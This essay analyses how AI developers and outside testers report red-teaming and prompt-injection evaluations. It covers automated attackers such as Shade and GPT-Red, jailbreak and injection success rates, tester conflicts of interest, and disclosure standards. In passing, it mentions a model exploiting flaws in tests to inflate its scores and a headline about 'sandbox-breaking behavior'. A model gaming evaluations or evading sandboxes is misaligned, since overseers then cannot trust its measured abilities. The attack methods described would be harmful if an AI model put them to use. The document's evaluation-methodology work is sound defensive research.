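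Anthropic now requires outside evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers switched on. When a classifier intervenes, an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in place of the one under test. In a test of prompt injection in coding tasks, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.70% against Claude Fable 5. But Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests in the Fable 5.1 test and 99% in the Fable 5 test. The two success rates are close largely because Shade was mostly attacking Opus 4.8 both times.

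Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. Anthropic publishes this breakdown. The combined rate is the right one for customers, because the same substitution happens in Anthropic's products, but it is very weak evidence of how well Fable 5.1 resists prompt injection.

### Gray Swan's several roles

Gray Swan tests models privately for developers, runs public competitions and publishes its own ratings. Its *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers findings rigorous enough to cite when they publish a model. Gray Swan and leading AI companies also jointly offered the prizes for a $300,000 competition in October 2026.

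These relationships give Gray Swan mixed incentives. A company that depends on developers' business has a reason not to embarrass them. Gray Swan also sells software that monitors and protects AI systems, and alarming results could help it sell more.

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public record of how models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) states that, unlike in its private work, it funds these evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. Self-funding means that no developer pays for a particular rating, but the company still isn't financially independent of developers because the money comes from a business that serves them.

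Gray Swan's launch announcement doesn't give the policy's terms, and a policy's value depends on them. To be convincing, this one would need to cover at least three relationships:

- The tracker rates models from companies that also buy private tests. Publishing each developer's share of revenue, as Transluce does for its donors' employers, would show how much Gray Swan depends on them.
- Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, and the tracker rates NVIDIA's models.
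- Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, is also on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. A recusal rule like Apollo's would keep him out of evaluations of OpenAI's models.

The first results provide only limited evidence about bias. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection compromised NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the worst result of any model. That is some evidence against favouritism towards NVIDIA. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both customers, took the top seven places on a benchmark of how often agents cheat at tasks. The scores alone can't show whether that ranking reflects favouritism or better models.

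Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lets outsiders examine and reuse its results but keeps the benchmark questions private, so that developers don't train on them and the test stays useful for future models. Readers therefore have to trust Gray Swan's choice of questions, which makes its conflict-of-interest policy more important.

FAR.AI is in a similar position. It calls its leaderboard independent, and it had previously tested GPT-5's safeguards for OpenAI. It says in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the leaderboard's attacks came from its own testing toolkit. If OpenAI fixed weaknesses that the same toolkit had exposed in private, its later models would do better on the leaderboard even without favouritism. They would also be safer against those attacks, but the ranking might overstate their resistance to other attacks.

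### Tests that share their attacks

Suppose that a human campaign and an automated test would each miss a dangerous weakness 20% of the time. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = P(people miss) × P(program misses, given that people missed)

If the tests are independent, the chance that both miss a weakness is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But if the program learned its methods from the same people, it will tend to fail where they failed. If it misses 80% of the weaknesses they missed, the chance that both miss is 16%, four times as high. Two clean results would then be much less reassuring than they look, even if the testers had no ties to the developer.

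Gray Swan's human and automated tests are not fully independent, because Shade, its automated tester, learns partly from techniques that people used in the company's competitions. Shade also learns by searching for attacks itself, so its results don't just repeat human ones. A reader can't tell how much Shade adds to a human result without knowing how many of its successful attacks came from the competitions.

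Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark has a more direct link, since it replays attacks that people wrote in competitions. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 report uses 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. Models that were targeted in the competitions usually score worse, because participants tailored many attacks to them. A developer that let the public attack its model could therefore look less safe than one that kept its model out.

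To address this, Anthropic reports the benchmark only for models that were not targets. This made the comparison fairer and allowed nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks to be included. However, the rates now measure how well each model resists attacks that people developed against other models. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% within fifteen attempts would probably be higher if the same people had spent weeks attacking Fable 5.1 itself.

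Overlap can also make an attacker look unusually strong. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it later used to produce the results, though against earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model because a real attacker usually can't practise on the exact system it will face. The resulting rate is useful as a stress test but probably overstates what an attacker could do in an unfamiliar setting.

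Fixing the system after a test also creates overlap. UK AISI used manual and automated methods to find a set of universal jailbreaks. OpenAI then strengthened its monitors against those jailbreaks and measured the improvement on the same set. To find out whether the fixes also work on new attacks, someone has to withhold some attacks from the developer.

The EU code bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission, if doing so would undermine the test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind report that they don't retain such data by default, and OpenAI offers the same on request when technically feasible. But these limits can keep a developer from seeing the attacks that reveal which weaknesses it needs to fix. To resolve this conflict, a tester could share some successful attacks with the developer and keep the rest for a later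 test.

### GPT‑Red and its own pupil

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of direct prompt injections from GPT‑Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI also used the fully trained GPT‑Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions in the same way for each of its main models since GPT-5.3.

Training a model on an attacker's attacks is a sensible way to make it safer, and the 0.05% rate is good evidence that the training worked against this attacker. OpenAI measured the rate in environments that it had held out from training, so GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't merely memorised answers to particular cases. But the model had already trained against the same attacker, and it may have learned that attacker's habits rather than how to resist attacks in general.

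Other results suggest that the 0.05% figure doesn't apply to other attackers. In the prompt injection results quoted by Schneier on Security, a single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, about 60 times as often. The two tests used different kinds of attack, so the ratio doesn't measure how much GPT‑Red's familiarity matters, but it does show that 0.05% is a poor estimate of the model's general failure rate. OpenAI itself reports only that the success rate is still "below 10%" for one class of direct injection that an early GPT‑Red discovered.

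A low attack success rate can reflect a weak attacker, and a stronger one can quickly make it obsolete. An older version of Gray Swan's Shade attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against the same model on the same 40 scenarios.

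A more independent test of GPT-5.6 Sol would use people or programs whose attacks were not used to train it. GPT‑Red could still contribute if OpenAI trained it further against the finished model, because it might then find new weaknesses instead of repeating attacks the model had learned to resist. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT‑Red, but once it uses their attacks to train the next model, it will need a different attacker to test that model independently.

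### What to state about each result

To show how organisationally independent the testing was, a report should name the tester and state who paid, who chose the targets, which safeguards were on and who made the final decision on the count. It should also state whether the developer could remove or change findings before publication, and disclose the tester's other business with the developer. The phrase "independent third-party testing" conveys almost none of this. Disclosing these details also protects a good tester, because readers can see what the tester was free to do.

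To show whether the tests are independent, the report needs a short history of the attacks, covering who wrote them or trained the program that did, which models they first targeted, and whether the developer had used any of them to train or repair the system. If two results share a source, that fact should appear beside both figures.

For GPT‑Red, one sentence would be enough: "In new environments, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct prompt injections from an attacker whose earlier attacks we had used to train the model."

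## What should a report disclose, and what do reports disclose now?

Companies, researchers and governments have published several lists of what an evaluation report should contain. Most of these lists are advice, and the legal duties are much vaguer. None of them requires a developer to report human and automated attacks separately.

### What the guidance asks for

In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators first state which of three kinds of claim they are testing: that a model has a particular ability, that its safeguards withstand a particular attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. For a safeguard test, the report should then describe the safeguards, the attack strategy, the software that carried it out and the budget, using measures such as turns, tokens, retries, hours and cost.

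OpenAI also wants reports to show how reviewing the results changed them. When the evaluator METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw scores implied that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A report with only one of these figures would not show how much the result depends on the reviewers. Red-teaming reports have the same problem, since Claude Fable 5.1's breaks can be counted as 11, four or zero.

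The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government, sets a broader minimum: the purpose of the test, the method, the system and its settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It is more specific about judges than OpenAI's list is. If a model scores the responses, the report should state that model's version, its prompt, and the extent to which people checked its scores. Almost every result should also have a confidence interval. In the post's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may not be any better.

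The *Best Practice* for automated evaluations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AAIMES Network) does not cover red-teaming. It recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which would also help with attack tests. The document builds on the US draft NIST AI 800-2, and both are voluntary.

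McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed disclosure list in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each. For example, a report should state what score would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether the developer chose that score before running the test. The information has to be in the report itself, because readers can easily miss details scattered across other documents.

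STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the report makes its flaws clear. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to matter for red-teaming too, but warn that they aren't sufficient for it.

STREAM has separate reporting standards for human and automated grading. If experts grade the responses, the report should describe the experts and how often they agreed. If a model grades the responses, the report should name the model and compare its grades with those of people or other models. The same split would work for attackers. A report would describe human attackers by their number, experience and hours, and automated ones by their training, attempts and compute.

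| Should the report state this? | OpenAI | AAIMES Network | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System and settings | Yes, including safeguards | Yes | Yes, including safeguards |
| Budget | Yes, in detail | Only as part of the method | Number of runs |
| Uncertainty | Not on its list | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator's ties to the developer | Not on its list | Yes | Not on its list |
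| Human and automated attacks separately | No | No | No |

OpenAI's list covers effort best of the three, and effort matters most for comparing attackers. The list omits financial ties, although OpenAI has paid some of its outside evaluators.

### What the law requires

Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

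In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but may have to publish only a summary, or nothing. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate that they measure what they set out to measure within the test (internal validity), that their results carry over to real conditions (external validity), and that other people can reproduce those results.

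At most, these rules distinguish tests by who ran them, not by whether a person or a program attacked. The wording of California's law does not rule out a combined total of human and automated prompts. Nobody could repeat a test without knowing who or what sent the attacks, so the EU's requirement for reproducible results should push developers to record the two separately, though those records may go only to the regulator.

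Anthropic states in its Claude Fable 5.1 card that one internal framework covers its duties under both regimes. The card is therefore only part of the record, and a figure missing from it may exist in a file the public can't see.

### What a reader can calculate from the Fable 5.1 card

The card, dated September 1, 2026, runs to about 200 pages. Five attack tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards take up three of them.

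*Trajectory Labs* spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, this result is compatible with a rate as high as one every 25 hours of similar work. An upper bound on the chance that another similar tester would succeed would be more useful, but Anthropic doesn't state how many people took part. With five equally active testers, that chance could be as high as 45%, and with two, as high as 78%.

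The candidate breaks came from four tasks, but the card doesn't give the total number of tasks, so readers can't calculate scenario coverage under any definition of a break. The tasks were the same ones Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, so the models can in principle be compared. However, if the same people tested each model, they had more practice by the time they tested Fable 5.1.

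10a Labs ran over 6,700 "automated and manual prompts" and couldn't produce anything that an attacker could use as a weapon. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.04% for this mixture. A reader can't calculate a separate bound for human attackers because the card doesn't give separate counts for manual and automated prompts. The bound for manual prompts would be 1.5% if there were 200 of them and 0.05% if there were 6,000. The card also doesn't give the number of hours 10a Labs spent testing.

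Anthropic's own automated attacker may call the model up to 400 times per session, though it can succeed after fewer calls. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model, shows the success rates in a chart, and concludes that Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Fable 5. If each run covers every task once, an attacker that failed at a task all eight times could still have a 31% chance of succeeding on the next run. The text lists the kinds of task but not the number of tasks.

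Anthropic discloses that it removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, and switched to a newer model for detecting successes that exploited flaws in the test. It then reran the test on all four models in the chart, so readers can compare those four with each other but not with the rates in earlier cards.

*Gray Swan's automated attacker*, Shade, tried to get useful information out of Fable 5.1 in conversations about 200 queries. Half were harmful and half were dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses. It succeeded on two dual-use queries and failed on the other 198. Because the card gives both totals, readers can calculate each rate:

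- For harmful queries, the rate is 0 of 100, with a 95% upper bound of 3.0%.
- For dual-use queries, it is 2 of 100, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 7.0%.

A single figure of 1% would have hidden the difference in the kind of information that leaked. The card doesn't state how many conversations Shade could have about each query, how long each conversation could be, or who decided whether the information was useful. Without the number of tries, readers can't compare the 2% with a human result.

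*Gray Swan's coding test* used the same attacker on 24 scenarios, each a file with a known software flaw. The attacker produced no working exploits, which gives an upper bound of 12% on its chance of success per scenario. It did get Fable 5.1 to write inputs that demonstrate the flaw in "some scenarios". Anthropic's policy allows this, but a reader who counts such inputs as successful attacks would need to know how many scenarios produced them.

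### Thousands of runs and five successes

The card's prompt injection results are much more detailed. In Gray Swan's benchmark, which replays 1,804 human-written attacks in 37 scenarios, Anthropic reports the following rates, where lower is better:

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
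| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Anthropic also gives the counts behind the first row. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5.1 in 1,653 runs, and one attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered in the other 5,471 runs, and four attacks succeeded. In total, five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. Even if every run were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.02% to 0.16%, a sevenfold range.

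The 1.0% figure for fifteen attempts is also a rough estimate. It is about fifteen times the one-attempt rate of 0.07%, as the formula for repeated attempts predicts when successes are this rare, so it seems to reflect the same five successes. A sixth success would have raised it by about a fifth. Even so, Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 is probably real, because Opus 5's one-attempt rate is several times as high.

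The counts also reveal an apparent inconsistency in the last row. For Fable 5, attacks succeeded in 1.13% of the runs that an older model answered and 1.43% of those Fable 5 answered itself. The overall rate has to lie between the two, but the table gives 0.6% for a single attempt. The two sets of figures must use different averages or different runs. For example, the 0.6% might weight every scenario equally, regardless of its number of attacks. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which readers can notice only because the card includes the breakdown.

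The coding tests with Shade show how much a result depends on the version of the attacker. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 when tested with the older version of Shade, which succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The order reversed with the stronger version, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. If a card named the attacker only as "Shade", readers couldn't tell which version had produced the ranking.

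In the test with the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. This is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because a classifier had chosen which requests to divert to Opus 4.8. The 2,826 it let through are not a random sample and may have contained the weaker attacks.

Anthropic gives results with and without an extra safeguard that inspects what the model reads. The safeguard cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. Readers need both measures to see that the safeguard stopped most attacks but barely helped against an attacker with 200 tries.

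Another test covered 110 web-browsing scenarios and replayed attacks that professional red-teamers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none did. The upper bound on the success rate with those safeguards is 0.3% per attempt if all the attempts were independent, or 2.7% if only the scenarios were independent.

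None of the tables of prompt injection rates includes a margin of error, and Anthropic notes that its highlighting of the best scores doesn't take one into account. In the text, it does acknowledge that two successes and five successes in 2,800 attempts on computer-use tasks are too close to tell apart. Elsewhere, the card gives margins for some scores but omits them for perfect scores, where they are most useful. On 300 election-related requests, the model responded harmlessly 99.67% of the time, with a margin of 0.66 points. Other models scored 100% with no margin given, although a perfect score on 300 requests is still compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

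The card also corrects a mistake in earlier ones. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed. Readers had no way to spot this. The setting can matter a lot, since the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and 40.30% without it. Correcting the mistake publicly was right, and the mistake is a good reason to record each run's settings automatically instead of relying on labels.

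### How other cards compare

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic calls its safeguards equally robust. Both could be true if the classifiers have become more accurate. But a filter that simply blocks less will let more attacks through, so the claim of equal robustness needs evidence from attack tests.

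Showing that two systems are equally robust takes more data than people tend to expect. Suppose an attacker breaks 20 of 40 scenarios with the old safeguards and 20 of 40 with the new ones. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −22 to +22 percentage points. A developer that claims two versions are equally robust should state how large a difference its test could have detected.

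Help Net Security also names three outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, and says they tested the "underlying model". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products share one model and that Fable has additional safeguards. A test of the shared model therefore isn't necessarily a test of Fable's safeguards. Readers can easily confuse the two, but a report can prevent this by naming the tested configuration beside every result, as the Fable 5.1 card mostly does.

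The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the new system card and repeatedly asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. On biological risk, for example, the scores rose, but Anthropic decided they weren't high enough to cross its next threshold. Thezvi asks what score would have crossed it. STREAM's criterion on ruling an ability in or out is meant to fix this problem. A developer could apply the same approach to attacks by stating beforehand how many breaks, and of what severity, would delay a release.

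Another of thezvi's objections shows why intervals are worth publishing. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 doesn't double the company's pace of AI research. The published estimate of the speed-up was 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so thezvi argues that nobody can rule out a doubling. Without the interval, readers would have seen only an estimate below two and had less reason to question the judgement.

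OpenAI's GPT-5 card describes its biology testers more fully than Anthropic describes Trajectory Labs. It gives their number as well as their total hours, so a reader can calculate that each tester worked for about 20 hours. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported 700,000 hours of processor time, which indicates effort but can't be converted into a success rate. Google DeepMind didn't name the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

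Because developers choose different tests, readers can't rank companies by comparing their cards. Anthropic includes some competitors in its results for Gray Swan's benchmark, and the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, has an attack success rate of 9.2% within fifteen attempts, but the models were tested under different conditions. Gray Swan tested Claude models without their added protections against prompt injection, while Anthropic understands that the other models ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with extra safeguards. That difference would favour the competitors, so it doesn't undermine Anthropic's lead. Qwen 3.8's results exclude the computer-use scenarios, which were Fable 5.1's weakest area, so the two models' overall rates cover different sets of tasks.

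FAR.AI avoided most of these problems by attacking four developers' models itself. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the test conditions as identical. A shared test like this is better than system cards for comparing companies, but less useful for finding out what a developer did about the weaknesses in its own model.

### A reporting table

Most of the gaps in the Fable 5.1 card would be obvious if Anthropic had to fill in the same ten fields for every test. A full report would give each test a row, but the table below gives each test a column so that the entries for two tests fit. Anthropic published no intervals for these tests, so the bounds are calculated from its counts.

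| Field | Trajectory Labs (human) | Shade's chat test (automated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Implied: testers can't get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, or find a universal jailbreak | Implied: an attacker can't get useful information in conversation |
| System and safeguards | Fable 5.1 with its safeguards. *Not stated:* whether an older model answered blocked requests | Fable 5.1. *Not stated:* the same detail |
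| Attack source | People, some of whom also used a weaker model. *Not stated:* their number, experience and other tools | A program trained on varied strategies, including attacks from Gray Swan's public arena |
| Adaptivity | Yes, with a lot of manual iteration | Anthropic calls Shade adaptive. *Not stated:* how it adapted in this test |
| Access | Sandboxed tasks. *Not stated:* what testers knew about the safeguards | *Not stated* |
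| Effort | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests. *Not stated:* how these were divided among testers | 200 queries. *Not stated:* tries and turns per query |
| Counting unit | Session and task. *Not stated:* total number of either | Query |
| Judge | The testers, then Anthropic | *Not stated* |
| Result and uncertainty | No exploits from Fable 5.1 alone, and four with a weaker model's help. No universal jailbreaks, so up to one per 25 hours | Harmful: 0 of 100 (up to 3.0%). Dual-use: 2 of 100 (0.2% to 7.0%) |
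| Funding and right to publish | Contracted by Anthropic. *Not stated:* publication terms | *Not stated* |

Reporting three more numbers would help the most. The number of testers would give a bound per tester, the number of tasks would give the scenario coverage, and the number of tries per query would let readers compare Shade's result with other attackers' results. Anthropic or its testers must already have all three.

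Developers might object that a form like this takes time, especially just before a release. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their much longer list and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also recommend that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best, which would save developers some work. Trajectory Labs, for instance, could have filled in most of its column.

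A more serious objection is that developers may learn to fill in the fields without telling readers much. The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid reporting rules encourage gaming, and McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent it by asking concrete questions. A developer can answer "Describe the testers" with a phrase such as "experienced professionals", but it is harder to be vague when asked how many testers there were and how many had broken a leading model before. Some tests also won't fit the form. A campaign to discover unknown risks has no fixed scenarios, so its row should describe what the testers found instead of giving a percentage.

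### What to keep secret

Some information shouldn't be public. The AAIMES Network names three kinds: dangerous material in the test itself, such as detailed questions about weapons; findings that would teach people how to attack; and test questions that developers could train on, which would spoil the test for later models.

It also recommends matching the level of detail to the audience. The developer needs full details of an attack to fix the weakness. A government institute might receive them too, under suitable controls. The public should get a general description that doesn't let anyone work out the method. The library could tell its chatbot's supplier the exact wording that reveals the murderer, and tell readers only that "one wording revealed the endings of 31 of 40 novels, and a tester took six hours to find it".

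The second version still contains a numerator, a denominator and a measure of effort. Totals like these rarely help an attacker, so the need for secrecy can't explain most of the gaps in the Fable 5.1 table. For example, knowing how many testers Trajectory Labs had wouldn't help anyone build an exploit. Anthropic describes the testers' general approach at some length, even though that is more sensitive than the number of testers.

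A few totals could help attackers. Results by type of harm can show them where a model is weakest, and they can use the time to the first break to estimate roughly how much work to expect. It makes sense to delay publishing those figures until the developer has fixed the weakness. However, long delays protect very little once a model is on sale. FAR.AI broke two leading models for under $300 each, so an attacker could find the weak areas without reading a report.

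When a developer withholds something important, readers need another reason to believe the result. Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. For 10a Labs's test, an institute could read the prompts and check how many were manual, how varied they were and whether the judging was reasonable. Readers would still have to trust the institute, but it has less to gain from a good result than the developer.

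Anthropic tried an internal version of this for another part of the Fable 5.1 card, the assessment of whether the model's own behaviour is safe. It gave an older model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked whether a near-final draft left out or misrepresented anything important. The instructions allowed omissions for competitive sensitivity, as well as for risk of misuse or lack of firm evidence. Competitive sensitivity is a much weaker reason than the other two for withholding a safety result. A reviewer that has read the internal discussions could catch omissions that an outsider would miss, but Anthropic trained this one and wrote its instructions, so it is no substitute for an outside body.

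For test questions, the AAIMES Network suggests publishing part of a test and keeping the rest private as a control. If a model fails on 1% of the published attacks and 12% of similar unpublished ones, the gap suggests that the developer trained on the published part, and 12% is the better estimate of the model's failure rate on attacks it hasn't seen. The network thinks evaluators would have to keep a large share private, because developers can generate many variations on the published questions.

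Evaluators can publish their results in full without publishing the whole test. Gray Swan releases the results of its Frontier Hazard Tracker under Creative Commons attribution terms, so anyone can examine and cite the figures. For human campaigns, evaluators could likewise publish the number of testers, hours, attempts, scenarios and confirmed breaks in the card, and share the transcripts only with people who need them.
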